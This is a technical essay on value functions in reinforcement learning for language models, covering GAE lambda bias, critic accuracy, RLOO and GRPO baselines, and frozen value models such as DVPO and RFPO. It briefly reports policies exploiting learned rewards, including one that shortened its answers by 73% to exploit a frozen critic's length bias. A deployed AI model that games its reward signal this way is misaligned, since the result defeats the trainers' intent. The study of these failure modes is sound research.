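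When $\lambda$ is 1, the differences telescope and leave $r - V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. When $\lambda$ is 0, every token except the last gets the credit $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which doesn't include the real reward. The policy then moves towards prefixes with high critic values, so the critic's errors become errors in the goal.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 after A, where the true value is 0.3, and correctly predicts 0.6 after B. The average credit for A exceeds the credit for B by

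$$(1-\lambda)\times 0.8 + \lambda \times 0.3 - 0.6 = 0.2 - 0.5\lambda$$

The true difference is −0.3, which the formula gives at $\lambda = 1$. Below $\lambda = 0.4$ the sign flips and training favours the worse token. More samples wouldn't fix this, which is why Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise. The error is temporary in the standard pipeline, because answers that begin with A keep earning 0.3 on average and the critic refits to them, but a frozen value model is never corrected.

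In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias at any $\lambda$. Their derivation correctly drops the term $-V(s_t)$, but the value function's predictions for later prefixes remain in the estimate. The claim therefore holds only if $\lambda$ is 1 or those predictions are exact.

A little bias can still be worth accepting. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It solved 29.4% of the problems when the policy's $\lambda$ was 1, 41.9% at 0.99 and 34.3% at 0.9. The best $\lambda$ depends on the answer's length, because the final reward's weight shrinks with every remaining token. *VAPO* (2025), from the same group at ByteDance, therefore sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$ for an answer of $l$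 tokens, where $\alpha$ is a constant. This keeps the final reward's weight in the first token's credit at roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long answer.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, found that a setting of 0.999888 trained noticeably better policies than 1 did on a set of reasoning puzzles. At 0.999888, about 40% of the final reward still counts toward the first token's credit when the reward comes 8,192 tokens later. Developers who compare only 0.95 with 1 would miss this setting.

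### How well critics rank the next step

A critic helps to assign credit within an answer only if it can tell a good next step from a bad one. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured this on two sets of mathematics problems, using models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. They closely estimated the true value of a prefix by having the policy finish it 256 times and averaging the results. They then sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the highest prediction to the step with the highest true value.

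For most of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic did this at close to the chance rate of 20%. Yet it looked well trained by a standard measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in final rewards that its predictions account for. This was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can predict final rewards well by telling easy problems from hard ones, but this doesn't help it choose between two steps in the same solution. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of the solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised common openings and couldn't generalise to the more varied later steps.

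VinePPO keeps PPO but replaces the critic with sampling. The current policy completes each intermediate prefix nine times, and the average reward is used as the value, so every estimate is unbiased and up to date. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the total time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one. Since the two methods differed only in how they estimated values, PPO's weakness here was the quality of its value estimates.

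### Pretraining the critic and then updating it

Yuan and colleagues traced one source of bad values to the common practice of initializing the critic from the reward model. Reward-model training shapes only the output at the last token. In their runs, the outputs were lower at earlier tokens, so the copied critic's predictions rose along every answer, good or bad. This made each $\delta_t$ positive on average. Earlier tokens have more of these terms to add up, so they received the most undeserved credit. The policy's answers became much shorter, and accuracy fell as soon as training began. At $\lambda = 1$, the same predictions would have been only a poor baseline, but the usual setting was 0.95.

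To fix this, they first freeze the policy before reinforcement learning starts, sample answers from it and fit the critic to the final rewards. They then use separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic's targets use 1, so that the final reward reaches every prefix at full strength, and the policy's advantages use 0.95 or a little more. With answers limited to 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME and the corrected version scored 41.9%. More critic pretraining didn't always help. After 100 steps of policy training, the score was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. The critic may have overfitted in the longest run.

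*VAPO* combines these changes with the length-dependent $\lambda$, several answers per prompt, an extra loss on correct answers and a looser upper limit on PPO's probability ratio. Starting from the same base model, it scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, more than ten points above DAPO, a leading method without a critic. A method with a critic can therefore outperform one without, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

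All of these methods keep updating the value function after pretraining. Yuan and colleagues update it on every batch, as do VAPO and, in robotics, Kernbach and colleagues. *VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and refits the value function to each new batch of answers before using it to compute that batch's advantages, so that its predictions match the latest policy. This technically breaks the baseline rule, because the refitted prediction for an answer depends slightly on that answer's own reward. The resulting bias is probably small when each batch holds many answers.

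### Critics that reason or see the solution

A larger critic doesn't necessarily estimate values more accurately. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and fitted critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to its values, repeating each fit ten times. The error barely changed with size but varied a lot between repetitions.

They offer a theoretical explanation. An ordinary critic maps a prefix to a number in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, but computing a value can require a long chain of dependent steps, which a fixed number of layers probably can't carry out, however wide they are. The argument rests on a widely held but unproven conjecture about computational complexity, and it concerns worst cases, so it doesn't establish that typical values are this hard to compute. Still, it fits the results on size.

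Shan and colleagues' generative critic writes out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt also states the policy's size and recent average reward. Asked to find the best of several next steps, it did better than an ordinary critic in every case:

| Candidate steps | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
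| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The same experiments give direct evidence that a value depends on the policy. GPT-5, a much stronger model, had a mean squared error of 0.164 when it estimated the 8-billion-parameter policy's chance of success from the partial solution alone. Giving it information about the policy cut the error to 0.129. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the policy's actual results had an error of 0.051. A strong model may be able to judge whether a solution is correct, but it needs evidence about a weaker model to predict how often that model will finish one correctly. After the generative critic is pretrained on the frozen policy, the critic and the policy train in alternation.

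Better value estimates improved the policy modestly. Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic and 50.4% with Yuan and colleagues' method. The generative critic used about 2.1 times as much compute per iteration as standard PPO.

A critic can also receive information that the policy lacks. Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critic, which they call a privileged value function, either the correct solution or the other sampled answers to the same prompt with their rewards. The baseline rule permits this because the information is independent of the token being evaluated. The critic must not receive later tokens of the same answer or that answer's reward.

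They trained 4-billion-parameter models with $\lambda$ at 1, so the extra information could affect the policy only by reducing noise. In all four experiments, the privileged critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary critic. It also led to higher rewards than the group average in the experiments that had a group to average. The largest improvement over the ordinary critic was on sudoku, where judging a partly filled grid without the solution means solving most of the puzzle. The critics had 20 steps of pretraining and continued to train with the policy. With only two or three runs per condition, the smaller differences are uncertain. VASPO, which also gives its critic the solution, scored 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points above PPO with two different models. Part of that gain may come from a second change, in which a copy of the policy that is given the solution reweights some tokens.

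### What carries over to preference rewards

All of these language-model experiments used rewards that a program could check. The algebra of baselines and $\lambda$ also applies in full to preference rewards, since it does not depend on where the reward comes from. The critic still needs to be refit too, because a value is defined the same way when the reward is learned.

The warning about initializing the critic from the reward model applies directly to preference training, where the practice began. However, Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team both did this successfully. Their models' answers were much shorter than the mathematical solutions on which PPO collapsed, so there were fewer biased terms to accumulate.

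Privileged information is harder to transfer to open-ended requests because they have no reference solution, but a critic could still receive the other answers to the prompt and their reward-model scores. VinePPO's sampling would also work, with the reward model scoring each continuation.

The size of the gains may not transfer from mathematics to tasks such as summarisation. One wrong step can ruin a mathematical solution, so finding that step is very useful. Readers' judgements of a summary probably depend more on many small choices. There is also less reason to want the fastest possible optimiser when the reward is a learned approximation, because a better critic would also help the policy find the reward model's errors sooner. Yuan and colleagues removed the KL penalty because their policy couldn't exploit a rule-based reward in the way it could a reward model.

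### Dropping the value network

If the critic is only a baseline, a developer can look for a cheaper one. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ answers to each prompt and uses as each answer's advantage its reward minus the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{(R_1 + \dots + R_k) - R_i}{k-1}$$

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, here treats the whole answer as one action. *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes a version for preference training in which $R_i$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and training still needs the policy, the reference policy and the reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that $\hat{A}_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the true advantage.

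GRPO's baseline is the average reward of all $k$ answers in the group, including the one being scored. The baseline therefore depends on that answer's own reward, which breaks the baseline rule, but Venkatraman and colleagues show that the only effect is to multiply every RLOO advantage by $(k-1)/k$. If the policy in the example writes four answers, this factor is $3/4$.

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage before rescaling |
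|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 1 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.45 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.73 | −0.73 | −0.55 |
| B, any | 0.6 | 0.53 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| B, any | 0.6 | 0.53 | +0.07 | +0.05 |

Both methods still rely on the value function. The other answers are independent samples from the current policy, so their average reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of $V^\pi(x)$, the value at the prompt. Across many groups it averages 0.45, the value a perfect critic would give. The estimate also follows the policy automatically, because each batch contains new samples. However, these methods don't estimate a value for any later prefix. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) also argue that training without a critic still involves values, but for a different reason. They show that, under certain approximations, the gradients passing back through the model carry information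 about future reward.

Every token therefore gets the same advantage as the whole answer. In the table, A receives +0.60 in one answer and −0.73 in another, although its true advantage is −0.15. The baseline result guarantees that the average over many groups is correct, but the individual estimates are noisy.

Group averages are especially useful for preference rewards because subtracting them exactly removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each prompt's scores, whereas a critic has to learn it. GRPO's original form, as Asadulaev and colleagues write it, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is riskier with a learned reward. Two answers scoring 0.60 and 0.61 end up as far apart as two scoring 0 and 1, so a difference that may be an error in the reward model gets the same weight as a clear preference.

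The main evidence on preference training favours dropping the critic. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared the methods on several datasets and base models, and REINFORCE beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3% in every combination. RLOO also outperformed PPO and two methods that don't use a policy gradient. *Back to Basics* argues that PPO solves a problem pretrained language models mostly don't have, because they start with a good policy and their gradients are less noisy than those of an agent learning from scratch.

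### Replies from those who keep critics

Group methods also have drawbacks. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of one half, the average reward of the other seven answers in a group of eight has a standard error of 0.19. Doubling the group to 16 only reduces this to 0.13, and it halves the number of different prompts in a batch of fixed size. Training must also wait for the slowest answer in each group. Venkatraman and colleagues give these figures and point out that a critic can work with one answer per prompt.

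*VAPO* argues that methods with critics can ultimately perform better because a critic, unlike a group average, can identify the step where a long solution went wrong. The VinePPO results support this for mathematics, where training with accurate values for intermediate steps outperformed RLOO and GRPO as well as PPO. Defenders of critics also question the earlier comparisons. Venkatraman and colleagues criticise studies including *Back to Basics* for comparing $\lambda = 1$ only with much smaller values. *Back to Basics* also predates the work on faulty initialisation.

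Fixing those problems doesn't reliably make an ordinary critic outperform the group average. Yuan and colleagues reported 48.8% on AIME for their method and 38.9% for GRPO with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. When Shan and colleagues ran the same method on a smaller model, it learned faster than GRPO at first but finished only 0.2 points higher on average across their six benchmarks. In *Le Critique*, the ordinary critic did worse than the group average on two of the three tasks in the main comparison. Critics with extra reasoning or information produced clearer gains, but none of these studies tested such critics on human preferences.

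Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a compromise, TETHER, whose baseline is

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho\,V(s_t)$$

where $b_{\text{group}}$ is RLOO's average of the other answers. Training starts with $\rho$ at 0, so a poor critic does no damage early on. After each batch, a least-squares fit finds the mixture that would best have predicted the rewards, and a smoothed version of that result sets $\rho$ for the next batch. The delay prevents an answer's reward from entering its own baseline. TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one and fell short on sudoku.

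## Second view: a frozen value model can replace the reward model

Every critic described so far learns from a reward model or an automatic checker that scores answers throughout training. Huang and colleagues remove the reward model and keep the value function. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), fits a value model to preference data and freezes it before policy training starts. The policy then learns about human preferences only through that model's predictions. They first posted the work in February 2025, and a revised version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026.

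Huang and colleagues argue that when the feedback is fixed, training the critic is redundant. In standard PPO, the critic learns about preferences only from the reward model's scores, and the reward model learned about them only from the labelled comparisons. Each step can lose information about what people want, but neither can add any. A developer could instead fit a value function directly to the preference data, with no extra labels and no reward model in between.

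They also consider values more useful than rewards for training a policy. PPO needs to assign credit to each token, but a reward model gives one score per finished answer, so part of PPO training goes into learning to predict that score from unfinished answers. DVPO learns these predictions once, before training the policy.

This argument is right about preferences, but a PPO critic also learns how the current policy finishes its answers, and data collected beforehand can't contain that. So how well a frozen value model can replace the reward model depends largely on what information it has about the policy it guides.

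### Fitting the global value model

Huang and colleagues' global value model is a network that predicts Q-values, $Q_\phi(\tau, s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prefix, $a_t$ is the next token and $\tau$ is text sampled from the policy. Including $\tau$ indicates which policy's answers are being evaluated, so one network can serve many policies. The training answers come from several models.

Write $q_t$ for the network's Q-value for the token at step $t$. Training minimises a temporal-difference loss:

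$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(q_t - (r_t + q_{t+1})\big)^2\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the finished answer's label at the last token and zero before it.

Suppose the data are answers from the data policy in the two-token example, labelled with their rewards. The predictions for C and D after A move to 1 and 0. The target for A is then the prediction for whichever token came next, which is 1 in 30% of the answers that start with A and 0 in the other 70%, so the Q-value of A settles at 0.3. The Q-value of B settles at 0.6. A perfect PPO critic would have the same values at the start of training, and the network learns them without sampling from the policy.

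Training the value model on the ±1 labels described earlier, instead of reward-model scores, removes the need for a reward model entirely, but the value model then learns only a rescaled win rate.

Huang and colleagues averaged the model's values over all the tokens of each answer to get the accuracies given earlier for the two kinds of label, both between 64% and 68%. The percentiles they tried instead, such as the 10th percentile of an answer's token values, were all less accurate, at between 56% and 66%. The test is harsh because it counts the values of early tokens, when even a perfect value function couldn't predict which answer would turn out better, so these figures look low for a model that is supposed to define the goal of training. A score read at the last token would probably be more accurate, and it would be fairer to compare with a reward model's.

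The temporal-difference loss may not be the best choice for training the value model. Labels reach the earliest predictions last, and answers in these experiments could be 1,024 tokens long. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, studied the related problem of learning values offline from preferences. They replaced the standard temporal-difference loss with what they call a value alignment loss, and their method learned substantially better from preference data. They tested a different algorithm, so DVPO might not gain as much from the same change.

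### Training the policy on frozen Q-values

DVPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and puts the frozen Q-value where the advantage would normally go:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t\, Q_\phi,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, Q_\phi\big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is PPO's ratio of new to old token probability, and $\epsilon$ sets its clipping range. Each training step changes only the policy's parameters. The policy writes a batch of answers, the value model outputs one number for each token in them, and the reference policy is used to compute the KL penalty.

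An advantage is a Q-value minus the value of the prefix. Using the Q-value without this subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, by the baseline rule, but makes single updates noisier. The next table uses the earlier choice between A and B, again controlled by a single parameter $\theta$, and assumes that all values are exact.

| Credit for the first token | Average push on $\theta$ | Variance |
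|---|---|---|
| Final reward | −0.075 | 0.077 |
| Final reward minus 0.45 | −0.075 | 0.026 |
| Frozen Q-value (DVPO) | −0.075 | 0.051 |
| Frozen Q-value minus 0.45 | −0.075 | 0 |

DVPO's credit is less noisy than the plain final reward because it doesn't depend on whether the policy happens to write C or D after A. It is still about twice as noisy as the final reward with a good baseline. Subtracting the value at the prompt would remove the rest of the noise in this example, and it wouldn't require another network, since the value of a prefix is the average of its Q-values under the policy. Labels of +1 and −1 help a little by centring the values at each prompt on zero, but they don't help later in an answer that is going well, when every plausible next token has a positive Q-value.

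An example from the paper shows the difference between a Q-value and an advantage. The question, "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?", contains a false premise. In a correct answer, the value model gave 0.21 to the word "not" in "not an island". In a wrong answer, it gave −0.62 to "is" and −0.48 to "an" in "is an island". Huang and colleagues read these numbers as the importance or correctness of each token. By the definition of a Q-value, though, each number predicts the final outcome given the whole answer up to that point. The credit for "an" is the change it caused, $-0.48 - (-0.62) = +0.14$. The answer had already gone wrong at "is", and "an" didn't make it worse, but DVPO's update still pushes the probability of "an" down. Over many samples, equal pushes on the other words that could follow "is" would cancel this out.

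A more serious consequence than noise is that errors in DVPO's values become errors in the training goal, as they do when $\lambda$ is 0, because DVPO never compares its predictions with a score for the finished answer. These errors persist because the value model is frozen.

### The equivalence lemma

Huang and colleagues support the replacement with a lemma. It compares the policy gradient computed from two sets of Q-values, one derived from a fixed reward model and one from the pretrained value model. Call them $Q^{R}$ and $Q^{V}$, and let $Q^{\pi}$ be the true Q-values of the current policy. The lemma assumes that no new ground-truth rewards arrive during policy training. It also assumes that both estimates are accurate, meaning that their errors stay below some small numbers:

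$$|Q^{R} - Q^{\pi}| \le \varepsilon_R \qquad |Q^{V} - Q^{\pi}| \le \varepsilon_V$$

The conclusion is that the two policy gradients are nearly the same, so it makes little difference which estimate a developer uses.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. If two numbers are both close to a third, they are close to each other:

$$|Q^{R} - Q^{V}| \le \varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_V$$

Each estimate enters the gradient as a multiplier on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so the two gradients can differ by at most

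$$(\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_V)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \big\rVert\right]$$

Under the accuracy assumption, both estimates are already close to the current policy's Q-values, and the bound follows in two lines. The calculation doesn't use the assumption about new rewards, so it would still hold if people labelled every answer the policy wrote. The lemma therefore doesn't derive the equivalence from fixed feedback, which was the point of the original argument.

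It also requires much more of the frozen model than of the critic. A PPO critic can keep $\varepsilon_R$ small, at least relative to the reward model's own scores, because it refits to the current policy's answers. The frozen model doesn't refit, so nothing keeps $\varepsilon_V$ small as the policy changes. For example, once the policy follows A with C 90% of the time, a frozen prediction of 0.3 makes $\varepsilon_V$ at least 0.6, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The bound also sums errors over an answer's tokens, so it is looser for longer answers.

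The lemma shows that a frozen value model can replace a reward model as long as the value model stays accurate for the policy being trained. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

The first version of the paper concluded that the analysis proves the "functional equivalence" of reward and value models when no new feedback arrives. The ICLR abstract says instead that training a reward model and then deriving a value model is "informationally equivalent" to pretraining the value model directly. The newer claim is easier to defend, since both routes start from the same comparisons, but it is also weaker, because equal information need not lead to equal policies. In the example, the frozen network still contains the rewards of 1 for C and 0 for D, which could be used to recompute the value of A under the new policy, but the update for A uses the stored 0.3 instead.

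### Whose values does a global model predict?

Huang and colleagues describe their value model both as conditioned on the policy, because $\tau$ is part of its input, and as policy-agnostic, because one frozen network is meant to guide any policy. Both descriptions can be true, since the network's output can change with $\tau$ while its parameters stay fixed. This only works if $\tau$ shows how the policy will continue.

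In the earlier dataset of answers by two models, the correct value after A is 0.1 for one model and 1 for the other, but a network that can't tell them apart predicts 0.19 for both. If $\tau$ held several other answers by the same model, the network could use them to estimate how that model usually continues and give each model its own value. If $\tau$ is only the answer in progress, it is "A" for both models, so both get 0.19.

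Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *$V_0$*, saying that DVPO "may lack discriminative power" when different policies write similar prefixes. This matters in practice because training produces a sequence of slightly different policies, and successive ones write very similar prefixes. Shan and colleagues' finding that even GPT-5 predicts a weaker model's success poorly until it has some information about that model is consistent with this objection.

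Zhang and colleagues' solution is to give their value model, $V_0$, a list of earlier prompts that records whether the policy solved each one. $V_0$ uses this list to predict the policy's chance of solving a new prompt. Its parameters stay fixed during policy training, but its predictions rise as the policy improves because the list then contains more successes.

They compared $V_0$ with an ordinary value model trained alongside the policy, using three policies of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often each model ranked a prompt the policy solves above one it fails. In the first pass through the data, $V_0$ scored 0.88 to 0.89 and the ordinary model 0.64 to 0.73. Over all of training, the gap was much smaller, with $V_0$ at 0.88 to 0.91 and the ordinary model at 0.83 to 0.90. A frozen value model can therefore track a changing policy about as well as one that keeps training,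 provided it regularly receives updated information about the policy's performance.

That condition matters a lot for DVPO, because the track record consists of scored answers and something has to keep scoring them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments a correctness check did the scoring, and in preference training a reward model or a person would have to do it. $V_0$ also predicts the value only at the prompt, before the answer begins, and assigns no credit to individual tokens. Its designers use it to decide how many answers to sample for each prompt and which model should handle a request. A successor, *$V_{0.5}$* (2026), uses the same model's predictions as a baseline during reinforcement learning and reports smaller and steadier gradients than GRPO's. In both systems the reward still comes from outside, and the frozen value model plays the same supporting role as in the conventional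 view.

### Results on preference data

Huang and colleagues tested DVPO in two settings. In the Base setting, they started from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. All the data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers rated by GPT-4 rather than people. They used 30% for supervised training, 50% to fit the reward model or the value model, and 20% for policy training. PPO and DVPO started from the same supervised model and shared their main settings, and the reward model and value model were fitted with the same lightweight technique. This is the fairest comparison in the paper because both methods used the same labels.

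GPT-4 also judged the results. MT-Bench has 80 conversations, which the judge scores from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, and AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. For both, the score is the percentage of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed competitor's. AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
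| 3B, supervised only | 5.22 | 10.4 | 8.19 |
| 3B, PPO | 5.33 | 13.5 | 11.54 |
| 3B, DVPO | 5.73 | 15.1 | 12.33 |
| 8B, supervised only | 4.87 | 10.3 | 9.79 |
| 8B, PPO | 4.98 | 11.7 | 11.14 |
| 8B, DVPO | 5.01 | 11.8 | 11.33 |

DVPO has the highest score in every column, but with the larger model its lead over PPO on Arena-Hard is 0.1 points, or half a prompt out of 500. With the smaller model the lead is 1.6 points. The tables give one figure per model and no error bars. If each prompt is an independent win or loss, a win rate of 15% on 500 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the smaller model's lead is about as large as the uncertainty in a single score. Variation between training runs would add to that uncertainty. The results also call for caution because the 3-billion-parameter models beat the 8-billion-parameter ones on all three benchmarks after reinforcement learning,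 which one wouldn't expect if both had trained well.

The results support the claim that DVPO roughly matches this version of PPO, but they don't establish that it is better. The PPO baseline may also have been weak, since the repairs to PPO's critic described under the first view greatly improved PPO's scores, though those tests were on mathematics.

The second setting, called Instruction, started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model that already follows instructions. The comparison methods were ReMax and direct preference optimisation (DPO). ReMax has no critic and uses the reward of the policy's most likely answer as the baseline. DPO trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model.

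| Benchmark | Mistral 7B, before training | ReMax | DPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.60 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 21.9 | 16.3 | 24.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 17.11 | 20.55 | 26.80 | 27.43 |

The gains over the starting model are large here, at 12.1 points on Arena-Hard and 10.3 on AlpacaEval. ReMax comes within 3 points of DVPO on Arena-Hard and DPO within 1 on AlpacaEval, but neither is close on both. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage over ReMax to DVPO's per-token signal. However, the ReMax figures come from a publicly released model that other researchers trained, so the two models differ in more than the form of the signal. The table also has no PPO model, the natural comparison.

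DVPO still used a reward model in this setting. UltraRM, an existing reward model with 13 billion parameters, labelled the answers used to train the value model, and only the policy-training loop ran without a reward model. The best results in these tables therefore support turning a reward model into a value model before policy training, which is a more modest proposal than fitting values directly to preferences.

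GPT-4 produced both the training labels in UltraFeedback and the benchmark scores, so a policy can score well by learning to write what GPT-4 rates highly. This helps PPO as much as DVPO and shouldn't distort the comparison between them, but it makes the scores weak evidence about human preferences. GPT-4 also makes mistakes as a judge. In one printed example, where the models compared two series of children's novels, it gave the supervised model and PPO 3 out of 5 and DVPO 5. It praised the accuracy of DVPO's answer, even though that answer wrongly places Harry Potter in a parallel universe.

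The ICLR version adds a test of the KL penalty, which matters more than usual for a frozen value model because it keeps the policy near the text on which the model trained. Huang and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Arena-Hard scores stayed between 37.5 and 39.2 and AlpacaEval scores between 41.0 and 42.6, and they report that every setting beat the baseline. MT-Bench was less stable, with 8.50 at the lowest coefficient and about 7.7 at the other two. That drop of nearly 0.8 is twice DVPO's largest lead over PPO on the same benchmark in the Base setting. (All these scores are far above the earlier ones, so the two sets of runs aren't comparable.)

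Huang and colleagues identify the value model's accuracy as the limitation to address, and plan to refine how they train the model. This is the right priority because the method relies heavily on the model's predictions.

### Memory and time

DVPO keeps three networks in memory during policy training and updates only one. Huang and colleagues measured the savings on eight A100 processors. The last row of the table gives the product of their figures for time and steps.

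| | 3B, PPO | 3B, DVPO | 8B, PPO | 8B, DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per processor (GB) | 41.4 | 27.5 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| Seconds per step | 23 | 13 | 70 | 48 |
| Steps to convergence | 600 | 450 | 1,250 | 810 |
| Total hours | 3.8 | 1.6 | 24.3 | 10.8 |

Total training time fell by more than half with both models. Memory use fell by 34% and 23%, well short of the roughly 50% stated in the text of the first version. The 8-billion-parameter runs split the work across processors differently because PPO had run out of memory under the simpler method.

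It makes sense that DVPO takes fewer steps, because its values are ready at the start, whereas a PPO critic has to learn its values while the policy is already training on them. Both pipelines fit one network to the preference data beforehand, so neither needs extra training at that stage, unless DVPO needs a reward model to supply its labels.

However, PPO is a memory-intensive baseline. Methods that drop the critic, such as RLOO and GRPO, also keep three networks in memory and update one, as DVPO does. By the earlier estimate, DVPO and these methods need 22 bytes per parameter, while PPO needs 40. Unlike RLOO and GRPO, DVPO can assign credit to each token from one sampled answer per prompt, but the DVPO paper's tables don't include either method.

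### An independent test on mathematics

No other group appears to have published a replication of DVPO on preference data. The closest independent test is in *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which replaced an automatic checker with a frozen critic. Li and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with ordinary PPO, using a program to check about 560,000 answers. They then froze the critic from step 800 and used it to continue training the policy from step 700 without the checker. In this method, which they call Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), the critic's output at the last token serves as the reward, and its outputs at earlier tokens serve as the baseline.

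The simplest version, in which Li and colleagues used the critic's raw output as the reward, failed because the policy's answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower values, so the policy could raise its reward by hardly reasoning at all.

Li and colleagues then had the checker mark 512 answers by the starting policy and used them to estimate how the critic's output changed with length among answers with the same outcome. Subtracting this length effect helped temporarily. One run reached 29.2% on the 2026 edition of AIME, compared with a best of 25.0% for PPO with the checker, but lost the gain as the length of its answers drifted. Training became stable once they replaced the corrected score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. An answer just above the threshold gets the same reward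 as one far above it, so the policy gains nothing by raising the score further. This rule matched the checker's marks on 93.4% of the 512 answers, which were the same ones Li and colleagues had used to set it.

After 300 steps, they evaluated the policies on four benchmarks.

| Policy | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.7 | 21.0 | 71.4 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
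| PPO with the checker | 25.2 | 21.7 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| RFPO, no checker | 25.4 | 21.7 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that RFPO performs on par with PPO. Their average scores are close, but the starting policy had already been trained with PPO for 700 steps, and another 300 steps with a perfect checker added only 1.8 points, so RFPO had little room to fall behind. RFPO added 1.1 points and fell slightly below the starting policy on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems. Two further runs without the checker gave similar results in the less precise evaluations during training, so the stability, at least, was not luck. The critic also ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well at the end of training as at the start. Each RFPO step took 28% less time than a PPO step.

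This result is encouraging for the second view, because a frozen value model supplied the whole reward for several hundred steps. But the conditions were easier than DVPO's. The critic came from the same training run as the policy, 100 steps later, so it had learned from almost exactly the kind of answers it would score. It was also trained on far more labels than a typical preference dataset contains, all from a consistent checker. Li and colleagues also needed the checker again to correct the length bias. With preferences, a similar correction would require people to judge a sample of the new policy's answers.

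The two methods also use the frozen values differently. RFPO sets $\lambda$ to 1, so each token's credit is the reward minus the value of the prefix. Errors in the values of unfinished answers then add noise but don't change the training objective, which depends only on the critic's prediction at the last token. DVPO uses the prediction after each token as that token's credit, so it needs accurate values throughout the answer.

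The critic was weakest at estimating those intermediate values. Li and colleagues cut answers off at various lengths and measured how often, given two attempts at the same problem, the critic ranked the one that would succeed above the one that would fail. It did little better than chance near the beginning, but was right about 60% of the time after 1,024 tokens and about 84% after 4,096. In one run they stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, when fewer than 1% had finished, and used the critic's value at that point as the reward. The share of problems the policy solved within the limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy when it had enough tokens to finish fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

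## Third view: one network can be both reward model and value function

DVPO and RFPO both start with a value function and use it to replace the reward model or the checker. In April 2026, Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, published Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), which instead trains a reward model so that its outputs before the last token also work as values. TCRM changes only the loss and keeps the ordinary preference pairs and architecture.

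A language model's architecture already allows one network to do both jobs, because its output at any token depends only on the text up to that token, as a value function's output should. An ordinary reward model, however, is trained only on its output at the final token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to complete answers can leave partial answers with arbitrary scores. In a summarisation example in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reward model's outputs were negative at most tokens and positive at the last.

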